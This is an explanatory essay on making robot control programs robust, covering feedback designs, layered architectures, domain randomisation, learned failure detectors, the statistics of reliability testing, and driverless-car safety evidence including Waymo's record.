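Li and colleagues call the links between these parts "active interconnections" because each link adjusts the information it passes according to the state of the parts it connects. Here, the arm moves to help the camera locate the handle, and the camera's images then guide the arm. In an ordinary modular design, the vision module would send the handle's position to the control module only once, and the control module would have to use that position even if it was wrong.

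Li and colleagues tested versions with different numbers of links on a four-handled lockbox, making ten attempts with each. The basic version opened the box three times. Adding the camera movements in step 1 raised this to nine, and the full version succeeded all ten times. Nearly all of the improvement came from one link, which gave the hand a better grip, so the results support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that more active links make a robot more robust. A jump from three to nine would happen by luck in only about one in fifty such comparisons, but the step from nine to ten could easily be luck. Another link, which reused movements that had worked before, made little difference.

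The full version also worked under changed conditions. It succeeded in all ten attempts when the researchers moved the robot's base by up to 30 cm and 30 degrees, and in all ten attempts on a box with five handles. It still worked with up to two fingers disabled. These results are impressive for a physical robot, but only the full version was tested under these changes, so it is unclear how much the links contributed.

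The design also takes a lot of work to transfer to other tasks, because people built every link by hand for this one. The program assumes that door handles are standard, that each moves along a single path, and that a handle is always at one end of its travel. It cannot recover if a handle gets stuck halfway.

Later work from the same Berlin laboratory goes some way towards fixing this. Mengers and Brock (2025), in *No Plan but Everything Under Control*, built a robot that opens a drawer without planning a sequence of steps. Its goal is a number that shrinks as the drawer approaches the desired position:

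g = (opening of the drawer − 20 cm)²

At each moment the program calculates how a small change in its commands would affect g, given its current estimates of where the handle is and whether the hand is holding it. There are usually several routes to a lower g, and the program follows the steepest:

next command = current command − k × slope of g

When the robot is holding the handle, pulling is the steepest route. When the handle's location is uncertain, a grasp would probably fail, so the robot first moves the camera to get a better view. If someone pulls the drawer out of the robot's hand, the estimated probability that it is holding the handle drops. Approaching the handle then becomes the steepest route again, so the robot retries without a programmer having written a rule for it.

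Mengers and Brock gave the program wrong initial information, added noise to the robot's sensors, moved the cabinet and took the drawer out of the robot's hand. The robot failed in 3 of 70 attempts, each time because of something the program didn't model, such as the arm colliding with itself. A conventional planner that calculated its whole path in advance did poorly under both uncertainty and disturbance. A planner that allowed for uncertainty handled wrong information well but struggled when someone took the drawer out of the robot's hand.

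Feedback of this kind works as long as the robot can recover from a brief error. Mengers and Brock say that tasks still need planning if they involve irreversible actions or require the robot to move away from its goal before reaching it. A mug robot that always followed the steepest route might push a wine glass off the table to get to the mug behind it, and the camera would measure the error only after the glass had fallen.

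### Layers that keep working

Feedback also stops helping if the part of the program that runs the loop stalls. In the usual chain of modules, a break anywhere stops the robot. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks divided the program by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects to reasoning about how they behave. Engineers would build and debug the lowest layer as a complete control system, then leave it unchanged and add the next layer on top. He called this the subsumption architecture, and built the lowest two layers and part of a third.

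Level 0 keeps the robot from hitting things. Twelve sonar sensors around its body measure distances, and one small module turns the readings into a map of nearby obstacles. If something is straight ahead, another module halts the robot. A third module treats each obstacle as if it repelled the robot with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. When the total force is large enough, the robot moves in its direction.

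Level 1 makes the robot wander. It picks a new heading about every ten seconds, combines that heading with the push that level 0 calculates, and sends the result to the motors in place of level 0's own command. Brooks calls this "suppression", and it lasts only for a set time after each message. If level 1 crashes and stops sending messages, the suppression expires and level 0's commands reach the motors again, without any part of the program having to diagnose the crash.

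Level 2 looks for open space in the distance and steers the robot toward it. Its headings pass through the avoidance module in level 1, so if a person steps in front of the robot, it goes around them and continues to its goal. Brooks intended this layer to use cameras, but the vision program wasn't ready, so he used sonar instead. Sonar errors sometimes put the goal on the far side of a wall. The robot would then stop where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out. Another module detected that the robot was idle and started a new search.

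The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision, although Brooks notes that the people around it were careful to move slowly. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. The robot performed well in untidy rooms, but Brooks reports no trial in which he disabled a layer to see whether the lower ones took over.

The design protects against problems in the upper layers but not in the bottom one. Levels 1 and 2 both rely on level 0's sonar, so a sonar fault affects all three. Gat gives an example in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Sonar pulses can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle, like light off a mirror, so the sonar fails to detect the wall. A robot with no memory will then drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier.

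Subsumption proved hard to extend to complex tasks. Its most ambitious robot, Herbert, was supposed to find soft drink cans in an office and bring them back. Gat calls Herbert's abilities impressive but says it was very unreliable, with no record of it ever completing the whole task flawlessly. Gat also quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried to build a subsumption controller. Because the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, engineers couldn't design the layers separately, and a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. In some situations, the lower layer should also have taken priority over the upper one.

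Gat had a stake in this because he had worked on rival designs. One of these controlled a small robot called Tooth, which collected foam coffee cups and took them to a lamp. Its upper layers gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding them. Tooth ran dozens of trials without failing, but Gat admits that its job was much easier than Herbert's. Tooth also couldn't do any other task unless someone rewrote its program.

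Several groups then settled on much the same compromise, in which three parts run at once. A fast controller links sensors to motors and stores almost no information about the past. A sequencer records what has happened and selects which behaviour the controller should run. A slow planner makes predictions and may take so long that the robot switches behaviour several times before it finishes. If the planner is late, the robot continues with a sensible behaviour, which preserves the best part of Brooks's idea. Current policies such as ZimaBlue's still have slow and fast parts, but their fast network mainly keeps movements up to date and isn't a separate behaviour that could take over.

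### Training on varied conditions

Hand-built layers and links cope with variation that their designers thought about. A trained policy can instead learn to cope with variation that appears in its training, and in a simulator variation is cheap. The standard method is domain randomisation, which repeats a short loop:

1. Draw random settings for the simulator, such as the friction of the objects, their weight, the lighting, the camera's position and the delay before a command takes effect.
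2. Let the policy attempt the task in that simulated world.
3. Adjust the policy so that movements that led to success become more likely.
4. Draw new settings and repeat.

A policy can't rely on a particular friction or camera angle if these change at every attempt. Researchers hope the real world will look like one more random draw. A policy with some memory can do even better, because it can estimate from the first few movements how slippery the object is and adjust its grip.

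In a well-known early success, OpenAI trained a robot hand in 2018 to turn a block to requested positions. OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, then used it to control a physical hand. In ten trials, the hand made a median of 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. With a policy trained without randomisation, the median was zero. The randomised training took the equivalent of about 100 years of practice, compared with about three years for a policy that only had to work in one fixed simulation.

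By 2026, developers were using the same idea with large policies, and further training on varied scenes had nearly removed ZimaBlue's weakness to moved cameras. But such a gain is little evidence of robustness to conditions that nobody thought to vary, and a simulator that models wet cloth incorrectly will repeat the error in every random world it generates.

The method can also fail when there are too many possible combinations. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate planner for each size of simulated lockbox, with 10,000 practice attempts on boxes whose handles locked one another in random ways. The trained planners solved about 30% of boxes with five handles and only 3.2% of those with seven, while a hand-written planner by the same team solved every box. They attribute this to the number of possible locking patterns, which grows so fast that the practice attempts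 rarely included the one being tested. The comparison is a little unfair to training, though, because each planner was a tiny network with 64 hidden units, its only record of earlier attempts was the last handle tried, and 10,000 attempts is very few by current standards. A larger network with a memory might have learned a general strategy instead of memorising patterns.

Ordinary domain randomisation maximises average success over the worlds it samples. If wet mugs are rare among them, the policy may learn a grip that works badly on wet mugs. The worst-case version instead maximises the stricter measure given earlier, the policy's expected total reward in the least favourable world in a set U. Training alternates between searching U for a world in which the current policy does badly and training the policy on that world until another becomes the worst. A second neural network can do the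 searching, with a reward for making the policy fail.

Suppose the mug robot can learn either of two grips, with these success rates:

| Grip | Dry mug | Wet mug |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 99% | 40% |
| Firm | 90% | 85% |

If 5% of the simulated mugs are wet, the light grip averages 96% and the firm grip 90%, so ordinary training favours the light one. Worst-case training compares their lowest rates, 40% and 85%, and favours the firm grip, even though it does worse on dry mugs. Ordinary training would also favour the firm grip if the designer made half of the simulated mugs wet, because the averages would then be 69.5% and 87.5%. The two versions therefore differ less than they seem to, since in both the designer has to decide how much wet mugs matter, either by choosing how often to simulate them or by choosing what goes into U.

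Worst-case training can stall if U includes a world where no program can succeed, such as one with a mug too greasy for any grip. A common compromise is to train on the worst tenth of the sampled worlds instead of the single worst one. The search also finds only the worst of the worlds it tries, so a good worst-case score in training doesn't guarantee good performance in worlds it missed.

### Learning from the robot's own failures

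Simulation and human demonstrations provide little information about the situations a policy's own actions lead to on a real robot. The most direct remedy is to let the robot try the real task and learn from what happens. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) did this in *π∗0.6* with a VLA from Physical Intelligence that succeeded π0.5.

The policy first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the task at hand. After that, it goes through a loop.

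1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot is about to make a serious mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all these recordings to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
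3. The program uses the predictions to judge each stretch of movement:

   advantage = steps left before − steps taken − steps left after

If the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 20 steps later it predicts 60, the advantage is 100 − 20 − 60 = 20, so the robot did better than predicted. If a shirt slips and the prediction instead rises to 130, the advantage is 100 − 20 − 130 = −50. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with added text that labels each movement's advantage as positive or negative. An expert's corrections always count as positive. In use, the policy always receives the "positive" label, so that it produces the kind of movement that went better than predicted.

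The labels allow failed attempts to stay in the training data without teaching the policy to fail. These attempts often contain good stretches that the policy can learn from.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On espresso and varied laundry, it more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model when its training stopped at the demonstrations. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. The improvement was large for the number of attempts used. In the box task, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Speed fell after the first round but ended at twice the original level.

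Some of the improvement in success may come from speed. Every task had a time limit, 200 seconds for an espresso and 600 for a box, and most failures in the box task happened because time ran out. A customer who didn't mind waiting would care less about those failures than about spilled coffee.

After two rounds of 600 attempts and no corrections, the policy folded a T-shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts. But it was always the same orange T-shirt, laid flat in the same way, so the 97% measures reliability in only one condition. The longer runs are better evidence of robustness. The robot made espresso for 13 hours, and in another trial it folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, though an uninterrupted run can still include badly folded clothes.

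The method relies on people to judge the attempts, reset the scene and intervene. The robot also explores very little, so if its policy never tries a better way to hold a jug, it can't learn that way unless an expert demonstrates it. Each further improvement is also harder to achieve. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% would mean halving the failure rate six to seven times. At 99%, a round of 600 attempts would contain only about six failures to learn from, quite possibly all with different causes.

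### Noticing failure and recovering

A robot that still fails occasionally can do much better if it detects its failures, as the earlier calculation with retries showed. John Munson, at the institute that built Shakey, argued in 1971 that a robot whose software can't fully model its surroundings has to monitor whether its plan is working. Gat turned this into a rule for the fastest layer of a robot program, which should "fail cognizantly". Gat reasons that nobody can write an algorithm that never fails on a real robot, but people can write algorithms that always detect their failures, so that other parts of the program can correct them.

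Taken literally, the second goal is also impossible, because detection depends on sensors that can be wrong. But detecting a failure is often much easier than preventing it. A robot may struggle to pick up a glass mug in bad light, but it can check whether its gripper has closed on nothing with one reading of the distance between its fingers.

Such checks are easy to add to a program written as steps, because each step has an expected result. A neural network that turns pictures into movements provides no expected results to check against, so current detectors look for indirect signs of trouble. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford thesis, describes a detector called Sentinel, which combines two monitors. The first compares successive predictions, which overlap because many policies predict a series of movements, carry out the first few, and then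 predict again. If one prediction goes left around a box and the next goes right, something is probably wrong. The second monitor is a general vision-language model that watches video of the robot and judges whether it is making progress. It can catch a robot that does nothing, which the first monitor would miss because the robot's predictions agree with one another.

Sentinel needs only recordings of successful attempts and a description of the task. It detected more than 97% of failures in simulated and real trials, but this counts alarms raised at any point in a failed attempt, including any that came too late to prevent the failure.

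A detector that works well with one policy may not work as well with another. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors, including Sentinel's overlap monitor without the video monitor, with two VLAs on six real tasks. They scored each detector from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it can catch every failure without a false alarm. With one of the VLAs, X-VLA, the overlap monitor scored 0.98 on one task and 0.18 on another.

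Their own detector, VLA-FAIL, also checks whether successive predictions agree, but it needs only one prediction at a time where the earlier monitor compares many. In addition, it measures how far the policy's internal activity is from anything recorded on the training data. The agreement check is good at catching jerky, indecisive movements. The distance measure does better when the robot repeats the same failed action over and over, and it tends to raise the alarm earlier. Together they add only one to three milliseconds to each prediction. VLA-FAIL scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on the real tasks. On LIBERO-Plus it averaged 0.94 with X-VLA but 0.72 with π0.5, which means very roughly that more than a quarter of its alarms about π0.5 would be false. (The score also depends on how often a policy fails, so some of this difference may not be the detector's fault.)

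VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the policy is consistently and confidently wrong, such as when it stops early or ignores its instruction. This is a serious gap because some VLAs fail this way. For example, a policy that puts soup in the basket when asked for butter still moves smoothly, through scenes like those in its training data. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, and they say that their detector offers no formal guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone for safety around people.

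False alarms from a failure detector matter more as policies get better. Suppose a robot attempts 480 tasks in a shift and succeeds at 99% of them. If its detector catches 97% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts, it will raise about five correct alarms per shift and 24 false ones. If each alarm brings a person over for ten minutes, the false alarms alone will take up four hours of staff time, and the owner will soon switch the detector off.

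A suitable response to each alarm can solve much of this problem. If the robot pauses for a second and takes another picture, 24 false alarms take less than half a minute. A sensible design therefore uses a sensitive detector to trigger quick responses, such as looking again or loosening the grip and retrying, and calls a person only if these don't help. The response also has to suit what the robot is doing. Pausing is unsafe, for example, when a mug robot is holding a tilted cup of hot tea over someone's lap.

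### Will more data and larger models be enough?

Some of these methods might be temporary. If a large enough policy trained on enough varied data can handle nearly every situation, nobody will need to design links between camera and arm by hand or add a separate failure detector.

The general argument for this view is historical. The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote in 2019 that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Recent results in robotics offer some support. The best LIBERO-Plus scores rose from about 70% to 87% within about a year, and GPT-6 Astra can control a simulated arm. Even Li and colleagues, who built their robot's links by hand, expect that networks trained as a whole could learn such connections in future. In a network that runs from camera to motors, every part can already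 influence every other part.

Agia disagrees, arguing that everyday surroundings vary and change so much that every robot will eventually meet a situation it handles badly, however large and diverse its training data. Agia also points to self-driving cars, where reliability in rare situations came from many mechanisms working together, not simply from more data or a particular kind of model. Agia therefore argues that designers should keep improving policies but also build systems around them that detect failures, trace them back to the demonstrations that caused them, and check that one action doesn't make the next one impossible.

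The claim about rare situations is surely right, but it proves less than it seems to. Every system fails eventually, including one with monitors, so how often it fails is what matters. Driving is also weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers designed many of those systems before today's large models existed. Their history shows what worked at the time, but it doesn't show what will always be necessary.

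The disagreement is better framed as a question of how fast failures decline as training data grow. Agia's case is stronger if they decline slowly. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of attempts and its owner needs 0.1%. If ten times as much data cut failures to a tenth, a hundred times as much would be enough. If ten times as much data only halved them, the owner would need more than four million times as much, which no company could collect. Benchmark gains from 70% to 87% success don't show which rate of decline is closer to the truth at 99%, where most of the remaining failures may have rare and unrelated causes.

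Even if failures decline quickly, a monitor could still be worth having. If a policy fails once in a thousand attempts and a monitor catches nine out of ten of those failures, only one attempt in ten thousand fails unnoticed. But this works only if the monitor can detect mistakes that the policy can't. VLA-FAIL uses signals from the policy itself, so it can miss a mistake the policy makes with high confidence. A vision-language model that uses the same camera as the policy may misread the same reflection. A force sensor in the fingers would still detect that the gripper was empty.

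## How much testing would show that a program is robust?

People who test physical robots often stop after ten or twenty attempts at a task, because each attempt takes time and someone has to reset the scene. Suppose a robot that handles mugs succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. Its observed success rate is 90%, but its rate over a very long series of attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

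Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval. If the robot's true success rate were 68%, it would have a 2.5% chance of 18 or more successes, and if the rate were 99%, it would have about the same chance of 18 or fewer. More attempts narrow the range slowly. With 180 successes in 200 attempts, it runs from about 85% to 94%, and halving that width takes about four times as many attempts.

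Comparing two programs is even harder. If both have a true success rate of 82.5% and each makes 20 attempts, their scores will differ by three or more successes about 30% of the time. So 18 successes against 15 is weak evidence that one program is better.

### Trials without a failure

Customers who want 99.9% reliability hope to see a test with no failures at all. If a program fails in each trial with probability f, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

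(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well once n is more than about 20.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Running 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that a program's failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1%, the level Brooks says customers require. At one task a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which most companies could manage.

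A good program can easily miss this standard by bad luck. One that fails once in 200 attempts fails half as often as a 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one failure, supporting the same claim takes 473 trials.

A bad program can also pass by luck. If a developer tests twenty versions that each fail 1% of the time, about one will complete 300 trials without a failure, and the developer may be tempted to report only that one. The developer therefore needs to choose the version and the number of trials before testing begins. Strictly, the count also restarts after any later change to the program.

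### What counts as a trial?

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that trials are independent and reflect the conditions in which the program will be used. Suppose a mug robot works perfectly in nine offices out of ten and always fails in the tenth, which has mirrored tables. Its overall failure rate is 10%. A tester who picks one office at random and runs 300 trials there has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would then wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%.

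If the tester instead takes the robot to 30 offices and has it pick up ten mugs in each, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 4%. For a failure that depends on the office, n is the number of offices, however many mugs the robot picks up in each. Similarly, the 50 hours of testing would include thousands of mugs but only a few days' weather.

The choice of test conditions can matter even more. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested scripted control of a simulated arm that picks up and puts down objects. The arm succeeded in all 68 scenarios on a prepared list, which by the formula supports a failure rate below about 4% for similar scenarios. But when Kim spread 10,000 attempts evenly over wide ranges of weight, friction and other factors, scripted control of the same type of arm succeeded in only 33.3%. Neither figure predicts performance in a particular factory, where the mix of objects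 would differ from those in both tests.

The number of conditions to test also multiplies with each factor added. LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors. If each had five levels, there would be 5^7 = 78,125 combinations. A robot making one attempt a minute without a break would need 54 days to try each combination once and about 45 years to try each one 300 times.

One attempt at a combination gives very little information about it, because one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. As Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboSeed*, LIBERO-Plus runs each variant once and pools the results. With about 10,000 variants, the pooled score is accurate to within a percentage point. But a failure on one variant could mean that the policy always fails there, or that it usually succeeds and happened to fail that time.

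A buyer who cares only about average success can test the program in conditions drawn at random from those of use, no matter how many combinations there are. Showing that a program is reliable in nearly all conditions takes much more work. To support a claim of at least 99% success in at least 99% of conditions, a tester could draw 300 conditions and run 300 trials in each without a failure. That is 90,000 trials, or about two months of non-stop work for one robot.

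Random testing is also poor at finding rare dangers. If exactly one of the 78,125 combinations makes the robot pour tea on someone, and all are equally likely, 3,000 random trials have only about a 4% chance of including it.

### Searching where the outcome is in doubt

Researchers can use trials more efficiently by avoiding conditions where the robot almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Kim's method works in two stages.

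1. The simulated arm makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over eight factors, including the object's weight, size and friction and the number of obstacles.
2. For each factor measured on a continuous scale, the program divides the range into ten parts and keeps those where between 30% and 70% of attempts succeeded. It then makes another 10,000 attempts within the ranges it kept.

From the results, Kim derived a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object that weighs m kilograms:

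friction coefficient = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The formula gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula. An engineer could use a correct formula of this kind to decide when a gripper needs rubber pads.

The evidence that the second stage helps is weak. Kim measured how often a statistical model ranks a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one; guessing would score 50%. The score rose from 75.4% to 78.0% with the second stage, but the lower score seems to come from half as many attempts, so the extra data alone might explain the gain. The second stage also covered only 31.1% of the zone it was aimed at, while Kim expected about 40% from sampling evenly within the same ranges.

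Even a better search would explore only the factors that someone included, and it could miss a rare dangerous combination of them inside a range where the robot usually succeeds. The robot's success rate in the search also would not predict its success rate in use, because the search deliberately tests borderline cases more often than they would occur.

Kim also ran seven VLAs on the 68 scenarios, and none ever succeeded. One of them had succeeded in 97.65% of attempts at LIBERO's Spatial tasks, in a different simulator. Kim concludes that benchmark scores don't predict readiness for industrial use. That is probably right, but failing every time, even with ordinary objects in ordinary light, could also come from a mismatch in how the test converted camera images or commands. The scripted controller's success doesn't rule this out, because a script might not use images or commands in the same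 way.

### Testing inside a learned simulator

Engineers have to build every scene in a conventional simulator by hand. A world model avoids much of this work. It is a neural network that generates the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's action. The policy chooses a movement based on the generated image, the network generates the image that follows, and the cycle repeats. If the generated attempts matched real ones, a developer could test thousands of conditions without a robot.

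In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked seven world models against a conventional simulator. They chose 60 pairs of conditions in which a small difference, such as in an object's position or angle, changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policies inside the world models.

The best world model for each kind of change identified the harder of two conditions in 68.5% of pairs for changes in position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. A second run of the conventional simulator ranked the conditions in the same order as the first in at least 95% of pairs. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

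Overall, the world models understated the change in 95.2% of comparisons. This figure exaggerates their bias a little, because no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But their estimates of the size of the change were off by 46 to 72 points on average, far too much for that limit to explain. A developer who relied on them would often think a policy was robust when a small change would make it fail.

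World models may still be useful for choosing between policies. Success rates from one of the seven correlated at 0.60 with those from the conventional simulator, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the correlations for the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. For now, developers need to check any result from a world model by other means. Zhang and colleagues checked theirs mainly against another simulator rather than physical robots.

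### Letting the robot run

Tests that reset the scene after every attempt miss problems that build up, such as a bin that gets harder to pick from as it empties. In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics had robots repeat a job for an hour and counted the interventions, which were the times an operator stopped the robot or it ran out of time and needed a reset. The mean time between interventions is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions.

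In the physical test, a humanoid robot took one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box on a moving conveyor.

| Policy | Tasks completed in an hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |
| π0.5, with Tommoro's training data | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| π0.5, with ordinary training data | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |

Tommoro's main comparison is between the first and last rows, but much of that difference comes from the training data, which included long recordings of people repeating the job without a reset. These recordings showed the policies how one attempt leads into the next.

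An hour is also a short test. Habilis-β needed 26 interventions, and π0.5 with the same data needed 38. If interventions occur independently, two equally reliable systems would show a gap that large by chance about one time in six. The difference in success rates is more convincing. Even with Habilis-β, a person had to help the robot about every two and a quarter minutes, which would be about 210 times in an eight-hour shift.

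Measuring time between interventions can make a faster robot look worse. When Tommoro sped up its policy in simulation, the robot completed 573 tasks an hour instead of 251, and its success rate rose slightly, but the time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39. The faster robot needed help more often because it attempted more tasks. It needed about 16 interventions per 100 completed tasks, compared with about 20 for the slower one. For a buyer who pays for help, interventions per completed task is a more useful measure.

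A continuous run tests endurance under conditions that change little. Tommoro's staff also shuffled the bins after five consecutive interventions, and refilled them if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. These rules kept the comparison fair, but a warehouse would have to pay someone to shuffle and refill the bins.

### 275 million miles

Driverless cars have much longer test records than any robot arm. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that people drove. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as one trial, so the rule for clean trials gives

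n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. This is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if its death rate matched that of human drivers. To have a good chance of showing that driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

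Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving, and the first calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it might be impossible to judge safety accurately until a great many of these cars are already on the road.

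The driverless taxi company Waymo has now reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. This doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation requires a record with no deaths. It also uses a national rate that includes motorways, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in five urban areas. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

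The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Its cars had about 3 of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference of that size. Even if the cars' long-run average over that distance were nine such crashes, near the top of the 95% interval for a count of three, the reduction would be about 85%.

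Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. This comparison addresses the objection that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found a smaller advantage. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 68% reduction in crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The study covers roughly 50 million driverless miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* lists crash rates that were 76% lower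 in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. They provide little information about how the cars drive in snow, which hardly ever falls in those cities. They also combine results from many versions of the software, so they reflect its average safety over several years better than the safety of the current version.

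### One power cut, many cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day.

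The 7,000 crossings were far from 7,000 independent trials, because the failures had a shared cause. The cars may have done well when counted by junction, but the day provided only one trial of how a whole fleet copes with a citywide power cut.

A small staff can provide remote help only while requests are spread out. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. Four or five people can handle the work if the requests arrive evenly. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 100 people.

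An event like this would barely affect crash statistics. Waymo says that its comparison includes a car stopped in the road if another vehicle hits it, but a car that only blocks a junction or delays an ambulance isn't counted. Testing whether the fleet is robust to power cuts would require measuring delays as well as crashes.

A company can rehearse such an event by switching off the lights on a test track or flooding its help centre with simulated requests, but it can rehearse only events that someone has thought of. Partly because such uncertainty would remain, Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

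## When is more robustness the wrong thing to want?

Making a robot program more robust can slow the robot down, and protecting it against one disturbance can leave it more exposed to another. Sometimes changing the room is easier than changing the program. A program can also cope with every condition it meets and still pursue the wrong goal. Robot builders have replies to all these objections, but the objections still limit how much robustness, and what kind, is worth having.

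### Braking on a floor that might be wet

Suppose the mug robot must always be able to stop within one metre, in case someone steps out of a doorway. Friction between the wheels and the floor limits how hard it can brake. If μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), a robot moving at speed v needs at least v²/(2μg) metres to stop. Setting that distance to one metre gives the highest safe speed:

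v = √(2μg)

On a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the robot can travel at 3.4 metres per second. If it must allow for a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, the limit is 2.0 metres per second. A robot that always allows for the wet floor takes 25 seconds to cover a 50-metre corridor instead of 15, even when the floor is dry.

The robot could measure the floor instead, for example by braking briefly and checking whether its wheels slip. If the check takes three seconds, it saves time on average unless the floor is wet on more than about seven trips in ten. But if the robot mistakes a wet corridor for a dry one and enters at 3.4 metres per second, it needs three metres to stop, and hits a person standing one metre away at 2.8 metres per second. A check at one end of the corridor also can't detect a puddle at the other end. Measuring is therefore better than planning for the worst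 when the floor is dry often enough for the check to save time, the reading stays valid until the robot needs to brake, and a mistake does little harm, which is not the case near people.

A simpler solution is for the robot to assume the worst about friction everywhere and slow down only near doorways and corners. This works because the safe speed depends on the clear distance as well as the friction. With three clear metres ahead, the robot can travel at 3.4 metres per second even on the wet floor.

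The formula also assumes that the robot brakes instantly. If it first travels for a short time t at full speed, the condition becomes vt + v²/(2μg) = 1, which gives these limits:

| Delay before braking | Dry floor | Floor that might be wet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 2.9 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 2.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s |

Cutting the delay from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds makes the robot faster on both floors. Robustness and performance compete only once a designer has run out of improvements like this one, and many robot programs are probably far from that point.

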